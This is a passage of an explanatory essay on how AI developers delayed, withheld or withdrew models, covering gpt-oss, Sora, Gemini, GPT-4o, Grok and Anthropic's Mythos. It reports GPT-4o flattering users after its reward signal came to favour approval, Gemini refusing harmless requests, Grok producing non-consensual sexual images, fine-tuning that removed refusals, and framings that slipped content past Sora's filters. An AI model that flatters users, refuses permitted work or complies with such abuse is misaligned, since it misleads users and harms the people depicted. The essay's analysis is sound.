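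OpenAI replied that someone could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. Both objections are reasonable, but a company survey reported by the Journal better explains why OpenAI held the watermark back. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Students who hand in ChatGPT's text as their own would be among the first to leave. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app in May 2024 and published the software that October, so the technique was usable in a mass product.

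OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Later that month, it said it would keep the underlying model out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of persuasion. Someone with API access could automate the tool and produce arguments tailored to many different people. OpenAI held the model back even though, by its own account, it was too slow and expensive for a mass disinformation campaign.

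In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities require stronger safeguards before a release. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. On 26 June, it released deep research models in the API, without having announced in the meantime that they had passed any persuasion test.

### The open-weight model

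Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. DeepSeek had published the weights of its reasoning model R1 less than two weeks earlier. On 31 March, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months.

OpenAI first planned to release the weights in early summer. On 10 June, Altman postponed the release until later in the summer for quality reasons, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected and "quite amazing" that needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not recall the weights once they were out.

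OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent on 17 July gave the second reason some support. As a precaution, the company treated the agent as its first product with "High" capability in biology under the Preparedness Framework, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI could block dangerous requests to the agent, but not to a downloaded model.

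OpenAI may also have wanted time to make sure its model compared well with Kimi K2, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot published on the day of the second postponement. Nothing OpenAI did afterwards confirms this, and the safety tests it described did take place.

OpenAI's researchers explained those tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Most safety tests examine a model as its developer releases it, with its refusals intact. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so the researchers did what a skilled attacker might do:

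1. They trained the larger of the two models to comply with harmful requests.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web.
3. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with o3, a model OpenAI was already selling through its own servers, and with other open-weight models.

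The altered model did worse overall than o3, which fell below the High level in both subjects. The researchers found that the altered model might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to its score without such training. The comparison included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

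These tests were a clear improvement on 2019, when OpenAI had not said what result would stop it from releasing GPT-2. This time it had a written threshold, tried to train the model to reach it, and asked outside experts to review the method. But OpenAI was still judging its own product, and an attacker has years to work on downloaded weights, with better tools than existed in 2025. Comparing a model with other open models also lets each developer justify a small increase in risk by pointing to the previous release, so a series of releases could add up to a large increase that no single developer had approved.

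OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025 as gpt-oss, in versions with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It had filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws.

The second postponement lasted 25 days. During that time, Alibaba released new versions of its open-weight Qwen3 models, including one for programming, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-4.5, also open-weight. Because developers had these strong alternatives, the delay could prevent only the additional harm from gpt-oss, which OpenAI's own tests suggested was small.

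## Video generators delayed or never released, 2022 to 2026

Video generators took longer to reach the public than gpt-oss, which OpenAI published about four months after announcing that it would, and some were never released. In the autumn of 2022, weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, Meta and Google described models that generated short videos from text, but neither company released one. OpenAI showed a much better model, Sora, in February 2024 and released it to the public that December, after three rivals had released their own.

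### Make-A-Video, Imagen Video and Phenaki

Captioned videos were scarce in 2022, so Meta's researchers trained *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) without them. The model learned what things look like from 2.3 billion captioned images and how things move from videos without captions. It made 16 tiny frames, added frames between them to reach 76, then enlarged them. On the kind of score Google had used for Parti, where lower is better, it got 13.2, compared with 23.6 for CogVideo, the best earlier system in the comparison.

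The Meta team used only public datasets and noted that this made the work easier to reproduce. Meta published the method and named the data but withheld the finished model, much as Microsoft later did with VALL-E. Stuff's *Google withholds public access to Imagen Video AI amid misuse fears* (2022) reports that Meta let people sign up for possible access but did not release the code.

Google's Imagen Video followed within days. Its first model generated 16 frames of 40 by 24 pixels, and six more models turned these into 5.3 seconds of high-definition video. Google Research's *Imagen Video* explains that people could use such a model to make fake, hateful or explicit videos, and that Google had trained it on "problematic data". Filters caught much of the explicit and violent material in internal tests, but stereotypes were harder to detect. Google decided to keep the model and its code private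 "until these concerns are mitigated", but did not say how it would judge whether they had been.

A second Google model, Phenaki, could follow a series of descriptions as if they were scenes in a story, and one demonstration video lasted about two minutes. Its developers withheld the model, code, data and any demo for similar reasons, but *Phenaki* (2022) was franker about them. The paper acknowledged that people could still tell the model's videos from real ones. It also said the model was trained partly on LAION-400M because the results were better, although Google had cited that dataset's contents months earlier as a reason to withhold Imagen. The team was already training a version on cleaner data.

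Runway, a New York start-up, released a similar model, Gen-2, in June 2023, eight or nine months after the 2022 systems were announced. Tom's Guide's *Runway’s ‘better and faster’ Gen-3 AI video model is coming* calls Gen-2 the first commercially available text-to-video model. Free models took longer to catch up. In October 2023, *VideoCrafter1* reported that there was still no general open-source model that made high-quality, high-resolution video, and introduced two to fill the gap. Google's later generator, Veo, did not reach subscribers to its Gemini chatbot until 2025, more than two years after Imagen Video was announced.

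### What OpenAI did with Sora before its release

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could generate videos up to a minute long. Only safety testers and selected artists, designers and film-makers could use it. According to OpenAI's *Sora*, the company was showing the model early to get outside feedback and give the public a sense of what was coming. Sora could still get cause and effect wrong, such as by showing a person biting a cookie without leaving a mark. OpenAI promised several safeguards before any release, including filters and a tool for recognising Sora's videos, but set no date.

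*Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that a month later Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the Wall Street Journal two reasons for waiting. First, OpenAI had concentrated on making the model as good as possible, and it was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E. Second, OpenAI was concerned about misinformation in a year when more than half the world's population could vote, and Murati said it would not release anything unless it felt confident on that issue. She was not sure whether the company had trained Sora on YouTube videos, and would say only that the training data was publicly available or licensed.

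OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. Outside safety experts tried a version without product safeguards early in 2024, but they began testing the product itself only in September. By December they had examined more than 15,000 videos. They found that a medical or science-fiction setting could get sexual content past the filters. They could also upload the most worrying video the model had made as the starting point for something worse. OpenAI added protections against both methods.

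OpenAI also built a filter for deceptive election videos. In a test of about 500 synthetic requests, it caught 98% of the violating ones, and about 11% of the requests it flagged were harmless. Because the requests were synthetic, the test is weak evidence of how the filter would have handled real propagandists. The filter was not used on requests from the public during the American election, because OpenAI released Sora nearly five weeks after the vote.

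The first outside tests of the product came seven months after OpenAI announced Sora, which suggests that safety testing did not account for the whole delay. OpenAI probably spent much of the spring and summer making Sora cheap enough to offer.

### The artists' leak

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora protested by putting a working connection to it on the website Hugging Face, where anyone could use it. In an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", quoted by Fortune (2024), they said OpenAI had recruited them as testers and creative partners but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was useful to artists. They resented the unpaid work and OpenAI's control over what they could show, but were not against AI.

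OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI also cut off access for all early users. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that public access lasted about three hours.

The artists had leaked access to Sora, not its weights, so OpenAI could end the leak by shutting off that access. The leak is unlikely to have caused the release, because it came only 13 days earlier, when the final round of testing was already under way.

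### The launch in December

On 9 December 2024, OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced Sora Turbo, which was much faster than the February version. The company admitted that Sora Turbo often got physics wrong and that it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone. Ordinary subscribers could make clips of at most five seconds, while those on the most expensive plan could make 20-second clips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers*.

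OpenAI also let only a small group of testers upload pictures or videos of people to Sora, because of the risk of deepfakes. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that most users could not depict people at all, but OpenAI's own announcement describes a limit on uploads. Artists had told OpenAI that they valued being able to animate real people, and the company planned to give more users access as its safeguards improved.

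Sora's launch excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI releases Sora, its text-to-video generator* (2024) attributes this to copyright issues, which would fit Murati's reluctance to discuss the training data. OpenAI released Sora there at the end of February 2025.

### Three rivals in one summer

Kuaishou, a Chinese video-sharing company, presented Kling on 6 June 2024 and claimed that it could make two-minute videos. To try it, a journalist for MIT Technology Review's China Report newsletter needed a Chinese phone number and had to join a waiting list and fill in an extra application form. On 12 June, the American start-up Luma AI let anyone use Dream Machine for free. It took about two minutes to make a five-second clip, according to VentureBeat's *Luma AI debuts Dream Machine for realistic video generation*. Runway then opened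 Gen-3 Alpha to paying customers. Its cheapest plan cost $15 a month and covered about a minute of video, as The Decoder's *Runway's Sora competitor Gen-3 Alpha now available* reports.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days after Sora's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Kuaishou begins a limited test of Kling in China | 112 |
| 12 June | Luma opens Dream Machine to everyone | 118 |
| 1 July | Runway opens Gen-3 Alpha to subscribers | 137 |
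| 24 July | Kuaishou opens Kling worldwide | 160 |
| 9 December | OpenAI opens Sora outside most of Europe | 298 |

Sora's matching time is 118 days if Luma's Dream Machine counts as comparable, and 137 if only Gen-3 Alpha does. Dream Machine's clips were much shorter than those in Sora's demonstrations, but the same length as those most Sora subscribers could make in December. Sora's holding time is 298 days, or about 380 in Europe. OpenAI therefore withheld Sora for almost six months after Dream Machine became available to anyone.

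Google, by contrast, rushed to release Bard after ChatGPT. Cost best explains OpenAI's delay, since Luma's launch did not reduce OpenAI's costs and OpenAI eventually released a faster version with shorter clips. Worry about elections may also have kept OpenAI from launching before November. By July, waiting could no longer keep realistic generated video away from propagandists, but OpenAI could still avoid being the company whose product made a fake. Concern about people's likenesses explains the limit on uploads but not the delay, since OpenAI could have launched with the same limit in the summer.

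### Movie Gen and VASA-1

Meta showed Movie Gen, a successor to Make-A-Video, in October 2024. It could make 16-second videos, add matching sound, edit an existing video on request and place a person from a photograph in a new scene. Meta did not release it. Chris Cox, its chief product officer, wrote on Threads that Movie Gen would not be a product soon because it was still too expensive and took too long to generate a video.

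Safety may have contributed, because Movie Gen could put a real person into a video, a function that OpenAI kept from most Sora users two months later. But Meta's later behaviour fits Cox's explanation better. In September 2025, it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, which relied at first on models from Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Meta is unlikely to have built this feed if it thought generated video was too dangerous for the public. It more likely found that other companies had better or cheaper models than Movie Gen.

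Microsoft described VASA-1 in April 2024 but withheld it for safety reasons. The model could turn one photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person speaking, with matching lips, expressions and head movements. With a cloned voice, such as one made by OpenAI's Voice Engine, it could make a stranger appear to say anything. Microsoft said it would offer no demo, product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulations. This condition effectively ruled out a release, because no developer can be certain of that.

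Microsoft gave up little by refusing to release VASA-1. Companies such as D-ID already sold software that made photographs appear to talk, though less convincingly, so withholding the model kept only the improvement in quality from the public.

### Open weights

The Chinese company Tencent published the weights of its video generator HunyuanVideo in early December 2024, days before OpenAI released Sora. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 in February 2025. As with Stable Diffusion, other developers' rules about faces or politics did not apply to these models.

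Running them still took expensive hardware. *CDG-MAE* (2025), which needed new views of 1.3 million images, named Wan and HunyuanVideo as the state of the art but ruled them out because they took too much computing time. The largest Wan model took nine minutes to make a five-second video on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. On the team's eight chips, the job would have taken more than 1,000 days. The computing time limits mass production far more than targeted fraud, because a forger who wants one convincing clip needs only nine minutes.

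### Sora 2 and the end of Sora

OpenAI was much more permissive about depicting real people when it launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with a social app for sharing the videos. Users could record themselves to create a digital character with their face and voice that other people could put in videos. OpenAI promised that users would decide who could use their character, and could withdraw permission or remove any video that included it.

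This was a reasonable safeguard for living people who joined the app, but it did not cover the dead. OpenAI had allowed videos of historical figures, and in October it stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful clips. After users imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, OpenAI promised stronger protections. It also promised copyright owners more control over their characters. Most of these problems were foreseeable, since OpenAI had tested how people misused likenesses before the first Sora and had limited uploads as a result. It relaxed that limit in a much more competitive market, then restored part of it under pressure from estates, actors and studios.

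On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website shut down on 26 April, and the API was to follow on 24 September. The app had alarmed Hollywood, as Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports, but OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing it. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted its chips and money for business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased.

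OpenAI seems to have decided quickly to close Sora. TechInformed notes that it had expanded the Sora API on 12 March and added a video editor to the app a week later. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also dropped a plan to put video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. If deepfakes had been the only reason for closing the app, OpenAI could have removed the characters and kept the rest. Cost, which Murati had named first in 2024, therefore probably explains both Sora's closure and much of the delay before its release 16 months earlier.

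### Seedance 2.0 and real people

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, restricted its video generator within days of letting people try it. The generator, Seedance 2.0, accepts text, images, sound and video together (Team Seedance, *Seedance 2.0*, 2026). In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, who runs a Chinese media company, uploaded a photograph of his face and got a video with a voice nearly identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that ByteDance urgently suspended the voice feature over privacy and ethical concerns.

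ByteDance also stopped users from uploading photographs of real people for video generation. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that it did so one day after the model went viral and gave no explanation. According to Sixth Tone, a staff member at Jimeng, ByteDance's video-making service, told Chinese media that the model would restrict the use of real people as reference material. The limit covered only what users uploaded. Ortutay's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (2026) reports that clips of users playing basketball with LeBron James were already circulating, and that Hollywood organisations complained that Seedance used actors' likenesses without permission.

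ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 globally in mid-March, but shelved the launch after several Hollywood studios sent letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) relays a report that engineers were adding safeguards against further violations, and Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the pause with people close to the company. ByteDance had already released the model in China, so the pause delayed access for users elsewhere, where the studios could more easily sue.

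## Models and features withdrawn after release, 2016 to 2026

ByteDance could restrict Seedance 2.0 within days because the model ran on servers it controlled. Other developers have made similar withdrawals since at least 2016, when Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay less than a day after launching it. One argument against long delays, based on these cases, is that a developer can release a product, watch what people do with it and undo any mistake. Rollback has worked well for some faults, but it left much of the harm done with xAI's image generator Grok unrepaired.

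### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts a model can change its system prompt within minutes, but restoring an older version of the model takes longer if the product is large. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without disrupting the service.

Meta launched Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022 with a public demo and downloadable weights. Users soon found that it wrote confident scientific articles with invented facts and references. Meta took down the demo on 17 November but left the weights available to researchers. It could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded.

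| Product | Time before the first restriction | What the developer withdrew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft), 2016 | Less than a day | The chatbot | No lasting return |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab), 2021 | About three weeks | The chatbot | A rebuilt version in 2022 |
| Galactica (Meta), 2022 | Two days | The demo | No return |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft), 2023 | Ten days | Long conversations | Looser limits from the following week |
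| Gemini (Google), 2024 | Three weeks | Images of people | A partial return after six months |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI), 2025 | Three days | The update | The previous version |
| Grok (xAI), 2026 | About ten days | Some image editing | Further restrictions, with gaps |

Most of the later withdrawals covered a feature or an update, although the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 removed a whole model.

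### Tay, Lee Luda and Bing Chat

Microsoft's researchers and its Bing team introduced the chatbot Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, and by Friday the company was apologising (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Twitter users had quickly got Tay to post racist and sexist abuse. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, said the company would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). A few days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online for a short time during testing. The company's next public chatbot, Zo, avoided politics.

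In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Users also learned that Scatter Lab had trained it, without proper consent, on private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed couples' conversations. The company suspended Lee Luda in January 2021, and the country's privacy regulator fined the company that April.

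On 17 February 2023, after reports of disturbing replies from Bing Chat, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It had found that very long conversations could confuse the model. Four days later, after users asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 per day. The limits reduced the problem without Microsoft having to withdraw a product it was using to compete with Google.

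### Gemini's images of people

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024. Users found that it misrepresented the race of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

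Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives two causes for the feature's errors. First, Google had adjusted it to show a range of people, since a user who asks for a picture of football players may want more than one ethnicity, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, such as those for a particular historical setting. Second, Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

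The first of these faults came from an attempt to correct an older one. Google had withheld Imagen in 2022 partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin. Google could have tested its correction on requests for historical subjects before launch, but it evidently did too little of this. Google's chief executive, Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024).

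On the day of the pause, a Google spokesman told Platformer that an improved version would return "soon" (*Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*). Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people came back in August, at first for paying subscribers using English, and without realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Competition did not bring it back quickly, even though OpenAI and Midjourney offered images of people throughout those six months.

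### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

To prepare a model for ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

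The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone describes a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatteringly. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, so training favours honesty. User feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training favours flattery even though the main signal has not changed.

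OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. The company's safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but it did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release.

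OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. The test shared a weakness with the new reward signal. Both treated users' approval as evidence of a good answer, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

The people who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although they had not been asked to look for flattery specifically. OpenAI's measurements looked good, and it had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

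By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew of the fault from user feedback and its own monitoring. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Because it still had an acceptable older model, it could withdraw the update without interrupting access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI then changed its release procedure in several ways:

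- Faults such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment.
- Its pre-release checks would include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates might first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it lets testers stop a release that users appear to like. Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared the longer one to a good report on a software outage. The longer explanation is still the company's own account, and it leaves OpenAI to judge when a tester's doubts are serious enough to block a release.

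### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. Interest grew on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

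Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed about 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. The CCDH's definition included anyone in swimwear, so its 65% figure does not measure the share of images made without consent.

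On 8 January 2026 (or 9 January, according to The Independent), X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. TechSpot (2026) found that this stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images through X's website or by pressing on a picture in the app. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also blocked such images within X in countries where they were illegal. Storey notes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that people might evade this block with a VPN.

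Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and told it that the subjects had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The test was small, but it shows that workable protections already existed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

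### Embarrassment, law and competition

Public embarrassment led to most of these withdrawals, usually within days. It was the main pressure on Microsoft over Tay and Bing Chat, Meta over Galactica, and Google over Gemini. Legal pressure was more important for Grok. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that Britain's media regulator had given X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X introduced its first restriction on about that day. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that California announced an investigation on the day of the second restriction. Concern about a legal claim may also have sped up OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT's Sky voice in 2024.

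Measured harm played a smaller part in these decisions. OpenAI acted on evidence about GPT-4o's behaviour, but did not report how many people the model's flattery had hurt. Outside groups estimated the harm from Grok, and published the largest estimates after X had announced its restrictions.

There is little sign that competition slowed the withdrawals of Gemini's images or the GPT-4o update. How quickly a developer acted seems to have depended more on what it stood to lose. OpenAI could substitute an older model, and Google could keep the rest of Gemini running. X, by contrast, was benefiting from the attention. On 6 January, two days before the first restriction, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. xAI's rivals were refusing such requests, so competition did not require xAI to allow them. xAI may instead have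 been permissive in order to stand out.

### Can rollback replace delay?

The argument for quick rollback starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. Google similarly said that Gemini might embarrass it again but that it would act whenever it found a fault. A long delay is certain to keep a useful product from people, and testing during that time may still miss the flaw. If the developer can remove the flaw within days, releasing the product and monitoring it may do less harm overall.

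If a flaw does *h* units of harm a day, and the developer takes *d* days to notice it and *r* days to remove it, the total harm is roughly *h* × (*d* + *r*), less any harm that can be repaired. For the GPT-4o update, *d* was about three days and *r* about one. A small trial before the full launch would reduce *h*, because fewer people would encounter the flaw.

In that sum, *r* has no limit once weights have been downloaded, and *d* can be very long if the harm is slow or hidden. Flattery was obvious within a weekend, but a gradual increase in emotional dependence might take months to detect, and a fraudster has no reason to publicise a cloned voice. Many people can also be affected even if the developer acts quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

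The harm may also be irreparable. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could open it. Restoring an older GPT-4o was a good remedy for future conversations, but it could not reverse any decision someone had already made on the model's advice.

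Rollback is therefore a reasonable substitute for delay when a hosted product's faults are easy to see and do little lasting damage, as with Gemini's historical pictures, but a poor one when a single use can cause serious harm. Even for hosted products, it depends on the developer's willingness to act, which xAI showed only in part. A short delay is sometimes also an option. OpenAI could have spent a few more days investigating its testers' doubts, and xAI could have tested how its feature handled requests to undress people before offering it.

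European law now puts more weight on prevention. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that removing content after the harm is done is far from enough.

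Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed a new rule. Large platforms already had to assess and reduce the risks of their services. She argues that this duty covered Grok, which X's three annual risk reports never mentioned. X took about ten days to restrict the feature. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and by December had still not decided whether X should have prevented the abuse.

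## Claude Mythos Preview and the releases that followed, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into computer systems. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, choosing to withhold it rather than rely on rollback. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards on its hacking abilities. Three days later, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off because of a US government order.

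| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected partners | 63 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models | 66 |
| 26 June | The US government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | 80 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 85 |

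### Why defenders went first

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose ability to attack software came from its skill in programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

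Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Its plan, Project Glasswing, was to give defenders access before attackers had a comparable model. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

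*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a reader's commentary, states the assumption behind this plan. Better models should favour defenders in the long run, because defenders can use them to fix the security flaws in public software, but the period before they have done so is dangerous.

Anthropic was mainly concerned about what other people would do with Mythos Preview, which it considered its best-behaved model so far. In *Overview*, hugobowne's guide to the 244-page system card reports that destructive actions had fallen to 0.8% in testing, from 25% two generations earlier. In the card, Anthropic said it decided against a general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

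Some independent observers agreed with the decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. That overlooks LaMDA, Imagen and several others, but his contrast with GPT-2 is useful because OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general fear about generated text, whereas Anthropic could point to specific software flaws.

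Anthropic hoped to offer Mythos-class models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

### What the defenders repaired

A head start is useful only if someone repairs the flaws in time. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The same post announced access for about 150 more organisations. Large companies could act on what they found. *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?* reports that Mozilla shipped a version of Firefox with 271 fixes, compared with about 25 in a normal release.

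Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 flaws (6%), according to its public count as quoted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, found by several Claude models, and knew of patches for 629 (12%).

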